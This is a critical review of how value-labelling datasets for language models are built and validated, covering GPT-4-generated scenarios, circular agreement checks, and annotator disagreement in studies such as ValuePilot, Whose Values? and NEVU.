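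GPT-4 marked each answer as aligned with, opposed to or unconnected with 58 specific value items, which convert to scores of +1, −1 or 0 on Schwartz's ten values. It did this five times under different prompts. One prompt asked for all the relevant items at once, another split the list in two, and a third went through the items one by one. A fourth told GPT-4 to play a sociologist and psychologist, and the last changed the order of the items. The majority answer became the label. If the five answers were too inconsistent, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology revised the result. (The formula that Yao and colleagues print for consistency rises as the answers diverge, so either the formula or the rule of revising scores "below 0.6" must be the wrong way round.)

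One of the red team's questions was how much hitmen cost. An answer that warned against hiring one received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence, while an answer that quoted prices received +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. Yao and colleagues describe these scores as the values that motivate each answer. The −1 for security makes more sense as a measure of the answer's effect, because helping someone hire a killer makes people less safe whatever motivated the answer. The +1 for achievement is presumably for completing the task, but quoting prices is little evidence that achievement motivated the answer.

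### Writing scenarios to fit a value

ValuePilot reverses the usual order by choosing the values first. Luo and colleagues picked six: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. Their toolkit then works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives some of the six values and writes a household scenario that involves them without naming them. To evoke safety and curiosity, for instance, it might describe a choice between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one.
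2. GPT-4 writes ten possible actions for the main character and scores each action on each value, from −1 (strong contradiction) to +1 (strong alignment).
3. In a separate session, GPT-4 reads the scenario and actions without the original prompt and infers which values they involve. If these differ from the values it started with, the toolkit discards the sample.
4. Four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology remove implausible actions and inconsistent scores.

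The finished dataset has 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions, or about eight actions per scenario.

Mittal and colleagues used a simpler method for their workplace dilemmas. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model one organisational value and its definition, and asked for a short dilemma about whether to uphold or violate it. They also told the model not to make the dilemma about any other value. They generated 50 dilemmas for each of 21 values and labelled each dilemma with the value given in its prompt.

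To build RobotValues, Han and colleagues started with details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, such as a 53-year-old married woman in Libya who works part time, and added a room and a time of day. A language model turned these into a scene in which a robot has to decide what to do next. The model then wrote 17 possible actions, each based on a different "value seed" such as privacy, honesty or efficiency.

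The labels come only indirectly from the seeds. For every action, a model wrote a first-person reaction for each person the action would affect and noted whether that person supported or opposed it. A model then read the reactions and extracted the value the action prioritized. These values can be very specific, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, later matched each value to Schwartz's ten values and to a list of ten norms for household robots.

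Because the method handles each affected person separately, its dataset comes closer than the other machine-made ones to recording whose value is at stake. But the people are imaginary. The Libyan respondent never saw the scene, and the label is a model's prediction of what someone in that scene would say.

Of 16,000 candidate scenarios, 8,707 remained after filtering. An automated check of scenario quality removed 3,080, and a similar check of the images removed 2,085. One author then spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining images and rejected another 1,366, mainly for malformed bodies and impossible objects. The automated check on value labels removed only 82 of 12,436 scenarios, or 0.7%. It may have removed many more individual labels, because a scenario needed only two passing actions to stay. The average scenario had about seven actions left out of 17, partly because the researchers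 had merged near-duplicates.

### Why values are easy to find in text written to display them

ValuePilot's procedure is circular. GPT-4 receives the word "curiosity", writes a scenario with cues for curiosity, and later rereads the scenario, which is kept if GPT-4 finds curiosity in it. The label records the instruction, and the check shows that GPT-4 can recognise its own cues. Luo and colleagues kept the value's name out of the text so that recognition wouldn't be too easy, but an unfamiliar option next to a safe one is a strong cue even without the name. A reporter covering a banned march, by contrast, isn't trying to convey a target value and may leave out the details a reader would need to identify one.

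Filtering by model agreement also changes the mix of scenarios. Suppose GPT-4 writes 1,000 scenarios about curiosity, of which 700 are clear and 300 are ambiguous. It then rereads them and labels 95% of the clear ones and 40% of the ambiguous ones as showing curiosity. The filter keeps 665 clear scenarios and 120 ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous share falls from 30% to 15%. A program with the same success rates as GPT-4 on each kind would find the intended value in 78.5% of the original scenarios and about 87% of the filtered ones, so filtering alone would raise its score.

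ValuePilot filters out scenarios that GPT-4 rates as ambiguous. People are most likely to disagree about ambiguous scenarios, so removing them makes value detection look more like a task with one right answer. ValueNet also removed divisive scenarios, but it identified them by disagreement between people. The scenarios that GPT-4 rates as ambiguous may not be the ones that people would disagree about.

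Other models don't necessarily score values as GPT-4 does. Luo and colleagues had four models from the Llama, Mixtral and Gemini families score the values in ValuePilot scenarios. Their scores fell within 0.2 of the dataset's in only 41% to 52% of cases. A small network trained on the dataset reached 67%, which Luo and colleagues see as a sign that it captures subtle differences between values. It is at least as likely that the network had learned GPT-4's scoring habits, which the other models had no chance to learn.

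The problem is weaker in datasets where the text came before the value labels. Nobody wrote ValuePrism's situations or Value FULCRA's answers to illustrate a particular value. Value FULCRA also sends inconsistent cases to people instead of discarding them, which makes better use of the inconsistency.

RobotValues lies somewhere in between. Each scenario began with one action per seed, yet 27% of the final labels fall under safety and only 1.4% under safeguarding sensitive information, so the labels are not just copies of the seeds. Han and colleagues also limited the influence of any one model by using five models from three families to write the text. Still, models wrote the actions, wrote the hypothetical reactions and extracted the values, so a bias they share would affect all three stages.

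GPT-4's successors would probably make fewer outright mistakes, but the check would still be circular. A stronger model should write clearer cues and recognise them more reliably, so it would pass its own check more often.

### Approving a label and producing one

Most of the human checks on these datasets asked people whether an existing label was acceptable. A label is much more likely to pass this check than to match the one a person would choose from the text alone. For the sentence about the minister who banned a march to keep the streets safe, a checker could reasonably accept societal security, power (dominance), conformity (rules) or, for the marchers, self-direction (action), so a model could pick any of the four and get full approval. But if two checkers saw only the sentence, one might choose security and the other power. Checkers can therefore approve most of the labels even if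 they would often disagree about which label to give.

The VIAS study shows that a small approval check can establish little. Mittal and colleagues gave two people 20 of the generated dilemmas, each with its assigned value and a definition, and asked whether the value was relevant to the central decision. One said yes for 17 and the other for 16. They agreed on 15 (75%), approving 14 and rejecting one. Because both said yes so often, they would be expected to agree on 71% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.14. With only 20 items, 17 approvals are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

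Annotators in this check saw every dilemma with the value it was meant to illustrate, so an annotator who answered yes every time would have given the dataset a perfect score. Including some dilemmas with the wrong value would have shown whether the annotators could tell the difference. Mittal and colleagues say the check doesn't establish that the dilemmas isolate their assigned values.

For Value FULCRA, Yao and colleagues had their three annotators label 200 items from scratch. The annotators' consistency with one another was around 0.65 on the 58 specific values and 0.72 on the ten basic values. GPT-4 was about as consistent across its different prompts. These figures don't show how often GPT-4 and the annotators gave the same answer, because each was compared only with itself.

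The annotators then revised GPT-4's labels instead, and their consistency was "much higher". Yao and colleagues take this to confirm that the labels are valid. But people who start from the same answers and change few of them will mostly agree, whether or not those answers are right. If each annotator changed a random 5% of the labels, any two would still agree on at least 90%. The annotators did say that many of GPT-4's labels were reasonable, which is some evidence that the labels are valid, though here too people were approving labels they had been shown.

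ValuePrism's results depended heavily on what people were asked. In the quality check, crowdworkers could add any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, and they did so 0.35% of the time. In a separate survey, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people in the United States whether they personally agreed with GPT-4's considerations for 100 situations, and whether their own perspective was missing. Respondents agreed with 81% of the considerations and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

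The 30% overstates the gaps because many people wrote only "Yes" or something too vague to use. Personal agreement is also a stricter standard than relevance. Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord, but someone could reject that duty and still see why a person might raise it. Even so, a coverage figure of 99.65% from the quality check would be very misleading by itself.

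The automated approvals in RobotValues have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues first had a model rate samples on a five-point scale, but it gave four or five points more than 85% of the time, so they switched to yes/no questions. Two of the authors then judged 101 samples of value labels, and the automated judge scored an F1 of 0.98 against their answers. This score counts "pass" as the positive answer, so a high F1 is easy to get when nearly everything passes. If the two authors had passed 98 of the 101 samples, a judge that approved all of them would have scored 0.985.

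People who label text from scratch forget some values. Sorensen and colleagues found that they could write more accurate lists of values than GPT-4, but GPT-4's lists were often broader. A person may readily accept a value missing from their own list once they see it. The most informative check would have one group label the bare text and another judge the model's labels mixed with deliberately wrong ones.

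### What generated data makes possible

Low cost is the clearest advantage of using a language model. Generating all of ValuePrism with GPT-4 cost $1,043.80, or about half a cent per label, while having crowdworkers check a tenth of it cost $4,680. Generated scenes can also cover situations that would be hard to record. Han and colleagues chose them partly because photographing conflicts inside real homes would invade people's privacy.

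The labels can cover a wide range of values as well as being cheap to produce. Sorensen and colleagues found matches in ValuePrism for 40 of the 41 rights they had identified in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A fixed list of 20 value categories would have no separate category for most of these rights.

Starting from a value also makes it possible to collect examples of rare values, such as hedonism and humility. A generator can produce 50 scenarios about each value, as Mittal and colleagues did, to give a program examples to learn from. This only works if the designers set such quotas. RobotValues has no quotas for Schwartz's values, and of its 59,612 actions, 22,171 are labeled security, 42 hedonism and five stimulation. A small collection written specifically about stimulation is more useful for that value than RobotValues.

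With generated text, researchers can also change one detail of a scenario and see whether the labels change as they should. News archives rarely contain such closely matched cases. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido this way with the sentence "Leticia kisses Marco". When they added that Marco was ill, health became relevant and counted against the kiss. When they added that Marco didn't agree, consent, which could previously have supported or opposed the kiss, clearly opposed it.

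Values are harder to vary than details. Mittal and colleagues had models answer the same workplace scenario twice, once with instructions to uphold all the relevant values and once with instructions that left out one, the target value. They kept a pair only if another model judged that the first answer followed the target value, the second did not, and both followed at least half of the other values. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model, between 384 and 803 met these conditions.

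## How far annotators agree on value labels

The makers of the main datasets reported agreement of just under 0.5 and then merged, resolved or discarded the conflicting answers. *Whose Values?* is the largest study of what happens when those conflicts are kept. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 people in the United States to rate posts from the social network X on all 19 of Schwartz's values.

### A thousand raters on X

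The posts came from the feeds of a separate group of 281 X users, who installed a browser extension that copied about 265,000 posts. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for raters, and to pick out posts that seemed to express the rarer values. People rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

Each rater scored 30 posts, rating each value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). To save time, raters first marked which broad groups of values a post reflected, then scored individual values only within those groups. Someone who skips a group presumably gives zero to every value in it, so if two raters disagree about a group, they can end up disagreeing about several values.

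The raters first practised on four invented posts, each written to express particular values, and couldn't move on until they gave the right answer. They then took a test on four posts that clearly did or did not express self-direction (action) or face, and anyone with fewer than two right answers had to stop. The test was lenient, because someone guessing would pass 69% of the time if each item amounted to a yes/no question.

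To measure agreement on a post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each rater's marks and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A person and GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| A person and the average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
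| A person and GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.294 |
| A person and a model personalised to them | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues call this measure "extremely conservative", because most of the marks are zero. Suppose Anna finds only humility in a post and Ben finds only caring. They give the same mark to 17 of the 19 values, yet their rank correlation is about −0.06. If neither finds any value, they agree perfectly, but there is no order to compare, so their marks for that post drop out of the calculation.

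Dropping those pairs is a good reason to think that 0.201 is too low. The case of Anna and Ben is a weaker reason, because most values are absent from most posts. It is easy to agree on 17 absences, and they disagree completely about what the post does express. Epstein and colleagues recommend using the correlations only to compare one condition with another, which seems right.

Agreement on single values is easier to understand in points on the scale. On average, a person's rating differed from the average of the other raters by 1.11 points. The difference was largest for caring and humility (both 1.62) and smallest for personal security (0.41). Epstein and colleagues conclude that humility, caring and dependability are the most subjective values. But raters rarely saw personal security at all, so nearly everyone gave it zero, which left little room for disagreement.

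For 18 of the 19 values, raters gave clearly higher marks to posts GPT-4o had picked out as seeming to express the value than to other posts. The exception was humility, where the picked posts averaged 1.43 and the others 1.35, so the marks from the raters as a group didn't match GPT-4o's selection.

### What an average can hide

If six people rate a post's humility as 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so the dataset would record the post as mildly humble. None of the six thinks so, since three see humility plainly and three see none. Ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average, but for them it would be a fair summary. The median is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't help, and a majority vote on whether the first post expresses humility ends in a tie.

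A model that predicts 2 for such a post has an error of zero, because 2 is the rounded average, even though none of the six people gave that rating. On average, each person's rating differs from the mean of the other five by 2.8 points, so the model looks far more accurate than the people.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a model labeller on 4,503 of these posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's typical error against the average rating was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for individual people (both figures give extra weight to large errors). The paper concludes that the model predicts the consensus at least as well as the average annotator. The results support that conclusion, but they are only weak evidence that a particular user would agree with the label on a post in their feed.

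### Fitting a model to one rater

Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts with high agreement, which raised its correlation with individual people's ratings from 0.165 to 0.294. To raise it further, they developed 25 calibration questions for quickly learning how a particular person reads posts.

In a smaller first study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, making 570 combinations of a post and a value. The researchers subtracted each combination's average from its ratings, leaving only the disagreement. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for as much of this variation as possible. One pattern might separate people who see tradition in any religious post from people who don't.

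The 25 strongest patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement, which is only moderately impressive because 51 people can differ in at most 50 independent patterns. For each of the 25, Epstein and colleagues wrote a question about the combination of post and value that weighed most heavily in it. One question is how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism, and another is how far the same post reflects novelty.

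All 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions. For each value, Epstein and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the mark a person will give a post from that person's 25 answers and the trained GPT-4o's scores for the post.

The resulting correlation of 0.334 is 66% higher than the correlation between two people. Epstein and colleagues emphasise that people agree with the model more than they agree with each other. I.e., the model is a better guide to a rater than another rater is. But a model could achieve this without knowing anything about the individual. When two people are compared, each adds their own idiosyncrasies, whereas a good estimate of the consensus adds none. If every rating were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated personal part, and two people correlated at *r*, the best possible impersonal prediction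 would correlate with a person at:

$$\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{0.201} \approx 0.45$$

Rank correlations with many ties won't follow this formula exactly, but it suggests that the much smaller increase from 0.294 to 0.334 is the fairer test of personalisation. Even that increase may come partly from extra data, because the random forests learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts. The same people also appear in the training and test data, with different posts, so the forests could have learned to identify some of them by their 25 answers, and predictions for a new user might be worse.

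There is better evidence that the disagreement is partly systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how much raters cared about a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. The eight are self-direction (both kinds), security (both kinds), stimulation, achievement, and power (over people and over resources). Chance alone would produce about one such link at the usual significance threshold. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak links of this kind among the experts who labelled ValuesML, so training or strict guidelines may reduce the effect.

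### Which values get confused

Rating 19 values on a seven-point scale leaves a lot of room for disagreement. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, choosing the most prominent value in a text. The dataset had 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. Each text went to two of the 12 annotators, who worked independently using a guide with definitions and examples. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, a kappa of 0.58.

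This figure is probably too high for ordinary text because of how Chetvergov and colleagues selected the 1,000 texts. Two language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, first labelled 43,165 texts. The researchers kept the 14,516 on which the models agreed, then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, with a limit on how many could come from one source. Requiring the models to agree removed two thirds of the texts, and, as with ValuePilot, ambiguous texts were presumably the most likely to be removed. Annotators still gave different labels to more than a third of the 1,000.

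The selection was also stricter for some values than for others. The final texts for security are the top 2% of 4,136 candidates, while the 100 texts for benevolence are nearly a quarter of 425 candidates. A difference in error rates between two values may therefore partly reflect how clear their texts are.

The label both models chose also became the reference, or gold, label. At least one of the two people chose it for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. The two people agreed on a different label for just 13 texts, so the reference labels are usually defensible. For 339 texts, one person chose the reference label and the other did not, and scoring against the reference counts the second person's label as wrong.

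Chetvergov and colleagues then gave the texts to 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably produced usable answers. On average, the models ranked the reference label first for 68.3% of the texts and in their top three for 89.2%. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, ranked it first for 85.9%, compared with 78.1% for individual annotators. Models had chosen the reference labels, so this difference doesn't show that Gemma identifies values better than people do.

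Half of the models' errors (50.9%) fell on a neighbouring value on the circle. When the researchers reshuffled each model's wrong answers at random, neighbours received only 24.4%. Some of the confusions ran mainly in one direction:

| Reference value | Read as | Share of texts | Share in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
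| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Models mistook universalism for benevolence more often than the reverse, which a blurred border between the two categories would not explain alone. Errors between stimulation and hedonism, by comparison, went in both directions. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 23 universalism texts that at least half of the models had read as benevolence, and found that the models had typically reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. The wording of the task may be partly responsible. Models saw only the names of the values, and in everyday language "benevolence" covers kindness to anybody, whereas Schwartz limits it to people close to oneself. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that giving the models definitions might change the pattern. The pattern also varied a great deal by model, and one of them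 read universalism as benevolence 80% of the time.

Selecting texts by model agreement also affects these figures. The dataset excluded texts when ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini disagreed over whether they expressed universalism or benevolence, so this confusion could well be more common in unselected writing. Doubtful reference labels don't explain much of the models' error. On the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the label, the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6%, and the same confusions recurred.

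### Predicting disagreement

Touché23-ValueEval includes the answers of individual crowdworkers, so we can study which arguments divide them. One argument in favor of a multi-party political system is that it would bring in new ideas. One annotator linked this argument to universalism, while another chose achievement and personal security.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* compares two ways of predicting which arguments annotators will disagree on. The researchers used the eight most common value categories and four workers who had labelled many of the same arguments. They counted an argument as disputed for a value unless all four workers agreed. The indirect method trains a model to predict each worker's labels and flags an argument when the predictions differ. The direct method trains a model only on whether the workers disagreed.

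The indirect method reached an F1 of at most 0.36, while the direct method reached 0.80 with Llama 3.1, a small language model. Imitation is hard because errors accumulate. If each of four imitations were independently right 80% of the time, all four would be right only 41% of the time.

The gap between the methods is probably smaller than it looks. Random guessing had a precision of about 0.5 for every value, which suggests that about half of the test cases were disputed, even though the workers disagreed much more about some values than others. The researchers balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrases, which they couldn't do for the indirect one, so the two methods were probably tested on different mixes of cases.

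Even so, the direct method shows that disagreement depends on the text. If annotators disagreed only because of occasional misclicks, a model could not predict from an argument where they would differ. The method can't distinguish an argument with two sensible readings from a confusing one, and the researchers accept that their data mixes noise and subjectivity.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tried instead to predict how a particular person would label a text. Five computer science students labelled the values, sentiment, emotion, argument and topic in 50 comments by Dutch residents on local energy policy. They agreed on values hardly more often than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.014). They may have agreed less because they were reminded in the instructions that judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives.

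The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 to predict each student's value labels. Without any information about the student, its average F1 was 0.217. Giving it the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the same comment raised this only to about 0.24. Adding nine similar comments with all of the student's labels raised it to 0.35 on average, and to 0.444 for the student who knew most about value theory.

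Those nine examples included the student's own value labels, but these don't seem to explain the gain by themselves. The model was also given value labels when the examples covered only one other kind of label, such as emotion, and it then scored between 0.22 and 0.25. The combination therefore seems to help, at least in this tiny sample. It is less clear that the model learned anything personal. It may have learned more general habits, such as how many values people tend to mark. Giving it one student's examples and testing it on another's labels would help to settle this, but Dobrinoiu and colleagues didn't do so.

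### Why annotators disagree

Low agreement could come from carelessness, vague categories, missing context or real differences in how people read a text. Researchers can't separate these causes using a single agreement figure, but they could with an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Design that would isolate it | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same people label the same texts again some weeks later | They often contradict themselves |
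| Vague categories | Some people get only the value names, others get definitions and examples | Definitions raise agreement |
| Missing context | Some people see the text alone, others see what surrounds it | The surroundings raise agreement |
| Different readings | Predict a person's labels on new texts from their own earlier labels, and then from someone else's | Their own labels predict better, even with clear definitions and full context |

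The last design needs those extra conditions because annotators who misunderstand a value can label as consistently as those who have a different point of view. For example, someone may mistakenly take benevolence to include strangers every time.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. Epstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, and agreement was still low. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) had crowdworkers and experts judge whether posts from the network VKontakte expressed any value at all. If carelessness were the main problem, the experts should have agreed much more than the crowdworkers, but kappa was 0.53 for the experts and 0.44 for the crowdworkers. The question is hard for anyone, partly because people online rely heavily on stock phrases, as Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya point out in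 *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* (2023).

The same comparison included GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which labelled every post three times. Its three sets of labels agreed closely (kappa 0.95), yet it matched the experts' majority no better than the crowdworkers did (both had an F1 of 0.65). It repeated the same mistakes, such as finding values in advertising. To learn how much of people's disagreement is equally stable, researchers would need to ask people to repeat the task too. Epstein and colleagues report no such test, so we can't say how much of the variation in their ratings comes from slips that a rater wouldn't repeat.

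There is more evidence that the categories are vague. When Milkova and Rudnev asked three experts about one value at a time, kappa averaged 0.30 over the ten values. Three other experts, who could assign several values to each post, averaged 0.49. (Their overall kappa was 0.60, but the average over values is more comparable with 0.30.) The two groups also labelled different posts, so the format may not explain all of the difference. It would make sense for the format to matter, though, because an expert asked only about conformity has to decide where conformity ends, while one who can also choose tradition or security can assign a borderline post to one of those.

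A good deal of the disagreement between annotators evidently isn't about fine distinctions between related values. Milkova and Rudnev merged the ten values into four broad groups, which should remove disagreement within each group, but average kappa rose only from 0.49 to 0.56. This test somewhat underestimates how much disagreement is between related values, because some neighbouring values, such as security and power, remain in different groups.

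Detailed instructions can raise agreement a lot. For *MAVEN* (2026), a benchmark of societal values such as peace and democracy, eight annotators used a rubric with 12 specific indicators per value and reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.88. The items came from a collection whose labels people had already verified, which may have made them easier to label. A rubric can also produce agreement by imposing an arbitrary rule. If annotators had to label every mention of a queue as conformity, they would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would be useless as a measure of conformity.

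Milkova and Rudnev (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* that a text may have several plausible interpretations, but that definitions from the theory rule out others. I think this is a useful limit on perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators carry information.

 

Someone who labels kindness to strangers as benevolence has misapplied Schwartz's category, however sincerely they read the text that way.

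The effect of missing context is harder to assess, because none of these comparisons varied how much context annotators had. Epstein and colleagues tried to remove posts that needed outside knowledge and showed replies together with the posts they answered, but agreement still wasn't high. However, their filter matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers only 70% of the time in a balanced sample.

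People also differ in how much context they need before they will choose a label. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar describes an experiment in which colleagues labelled sentences about AI from parliamentary speeches, using a list of 67 values. They could also answer that there was no value or that they needed more context. One annotator abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those 7. Agreement was poor overall, partly because the list included near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy.

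Pretnar Žagar's annotators were also unsure whose values to label. In one speech, a British member of parliament who hates driving tells colleagues who enjoy it to consider people who would welcome driverless cars. The speaker could be defending convenience, and the colleagues could be defending independence. Two annotators who understand the speech the same way could still give it different labels if one labels only the speaker's values and the other labels the values of everyone mentioned.

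Some of the disagreement about posts on X has the same source. Epstein and colleagues let raters explain their answers, and two raters commented on a post about a magnetic storm. One praised the post for giving people useful information, which suggests the value of caring. The other wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which suggests humility and nature. The first rater was judging the person who posted and the second was judging what the post described, so a more precise question would probably have led them to agree.

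It might not have helped with a post about a football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater chose caring and dependability because the player was showing gratitude, while another read the post as a story about his success and chose achievement. Both were looking at the same person but differed over what mattered most in the post.

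## Tests that add the actor and the surrounding events

Annotators sometimes disagree because they are labelling different people's values, or because they can't see what happened before and after the sentence. Naming the actor and showing more of the story ought to help with both problems. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues released NEVU (News Event-centric Value Understanding), a news benchmark that adds this information to value labelling. Other researchers had already linked moral judgements to actors, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

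### Moral roles in tweets and news

This earlier work uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. These pairs are grounds for calling an act right or wrong, so they differ from Schwartz's values. But the label "care/harm", like "security", is incomplete, because it doesn't show who is harming whom.

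In *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning*, Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021) used 1,599 tweets by US politicians that already had foundation labels. Crowdworkers marked who filled the roles that go with each tweet's foundation. For care/harm, the roles are the one who needs care or suffers harm, the one who causes harm and the one who provides care. Average alpha ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 across the foundations. This is higher than in most value datasets, but the workers knew the foundation in advance, which made their task easier.

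Two tweets about the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the US health insurance law, show why roles matter. A conservative politician promises to protect small businesses in Mississippi from the law's expensive mandates, while a liberal politician praises the law as a life saver for people with pre-existing conditions. Both tweets have the label "care/harm", but the law is described as causing harm in the first and providing care in the second.

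The same pattern appears across the tweets on this law. Left and right differed only moderately in how often they used care/harm, with a z-score of 2.2 (the gap between their rates, relative to chance variation). They differed much more in the role they gave the law. The left more often described it as a provider of care (z-score 5.6), while the right more often described it as a cause of harm (z-score 5.7). Roy and colleagues listed the most partisan roles they found, so other roles would separate the parties less well.

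They also tested whether roles help a program recognise the foundation. Their program predicted both, and they forced the two predictions to match, so that a tweet with an "entity causing harm" had to be a care/harm tweet. F1 for the foundations, weighted by how common each foundation is, rose from 69.2 to 74.4. This is weaker evidence that actors are useful than it seems, because each role belongs to only one foundation. The program was in effect predicting the foundation twice, and combining two predictions usually helps. F1 for the roles rose by only 1.2 points.

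A news sentence may not mention the people an event affects. In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) labelled 5,494 moral events in 474 US news articles. Each event has an agent who acts, a patient who is helped or harmed, and at least one of the ten moral categories that make up the five pairs. One example mentions the invalidation of the Defense of Marriage Act, a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The word "invalidated" sounds harmful, and the sentence doesn't mention same-sex couples. An annotator who has read the headline and knows the law can add them as the patient and label the event as care and fairness.

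Recording the patient can also show that two apparently conflicting labels are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators sometimes gave opposite labels to the same court ruling because one had the losing side in mind and the other the winning side. Their guidelines are still ambiguous in another way, because annotators should label from the author's perspective but also reflect how the patient perceives the act. If a newspaper approves of a fine on a polluting company, the first rule suggests fairness and the second suggests harm.

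Programs were much worse at identifying who was affected (the patient) than who acted (the agent). The best F1 for word overlap with the annotators' answers was 42 for patients and 61 for agents, presumably because patients often go unmentioned.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement both with and without letting the second annotator see the first one's work, which is a rare comparison. In 17% of the articles, two people annotated independently and a third merged the results. Alpha was 0.67 for the moral category and 0.64 for the patient. In the rest, the second person revised the first person's annotations, and alpha between the original and revised versions was 0.92 for both. The two methods covered different articles, but most of the gap probably comes from people leaving existing answers alone. The people who checked NEVU's labels also judged existing answers.

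Context doesn't remove disagreement either. In *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024), five annotators read news articles in full before labelling the events in them, and considered the actor's intention and the effect on whoever was acted on. On 25 shared articles, they agreed fairly well about which of the ten categories an event expressed (mean kappa 0.72), but less well about whether it expressed any (0.53). Experts who judged whether isolated VKontakte posts expressed a value had also reached 0.53. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but reading the whole article evidently didn't make this judgment easy.

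### How NEVU divides an article

Wang and colleagues collected 2,865 English articles, 1,755 from the existing UKnow dataset and 1,110 from Wikinews. To find more examples of rare values, they had OpenAI models suggest search terms, such as "land desertification" for protecting the environment. They then screened every article with a small OpenAI model, which removed, among other things, highly sensitive stories "where value interpretation may vary substantially across perspectives". ValueNet and ValuePilot also filtered out divisive texts, but the loss is greater here because the actors on different sides of a divisive story are the ones whose values most need to be told apart.

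NEVU breaks each article into units of four sizes. One of its examples is a report about a knife attack at the Paris police headquarters.

| Unit | Contents | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subevent | One small event, with the sentences that support it | The attacker stabs victims | About 26,000 |
| Action chain | Closely linked actions and their immediate results | The attack, the stabbings, and the deaths and injuries | About 9,000 |
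| Story episode | A wider part of the story | The response by police and government | About 8,000 |
| Article | The full text | The whole report | 2,865 |

(Wang and colleagues call the two middle sizes behaviour-based and story-based composite events.)

An article averages about four main actors. Wang and colleagues merge different names for the same actor and sometimes replace individuals with a role, so the actors in the Paris report include "the attacker", "law enforcement and authorities" and "government and political leaders". This keeps the labels consistent across an article, but it can merge people with opposing aims. In a report about a minister and a parliamentary rival, the label "political leaders" would hide the difference between them that NEVU is meant to capture.

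The reference answer for a unit *u* and an actor *a* is a pair of sets:

$$Y^{+}_{u,a} \subseteq V, \qquad Y^{-}_{u,a} \subseteq V$$

*V* is Kiesel and colleagues' list of 54 values. The first set holds the aligned values and the second the contradictory ones. The attacker gets contradictory labels such as "have a safe country" and "have good health", while institutional actors get aligned ones such as "be courageous". A value can be in both sets if an actor serves it in one way and violates it in another. There are 168,061 labels in total, about 77% of them aligned.

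### Who chose the labels

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner first independently proposed values and directions for each unit and actor. A label became final when all three proposed the same value with the same direction, which happened for 77,913 labels, or 46.4% of the total.

All other proposals went to a second panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the article, the unit, the actor and the value's definition, and answered whether the evidence supported the proposed label. Three yes answers made the label final, and three no answers removed it. This step added another 75,048 labels (44.7%). When the panel split, student annotators decided, and a label was kept only if every annotator accepted it. They contributed the remaining 15,100 labels (9.0%).

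So 91% of the labels became final without a person looking at them. The labels from the second panel deserve the most caution, because a value could reach that panel even if only one of the first three models had proposed it, and the second panel only had to approve it. Requiring three votes makes the check stricter, but how much depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model wrongly approved 20% of bad labels, all three would approve 0.8% of them if their errors were unrelated, and 20% if they always made the same errors.

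The human stage also favours uncontroversial labels. If two annotators accept a value and a third finds it doubtful, NEVU records the value as absent.

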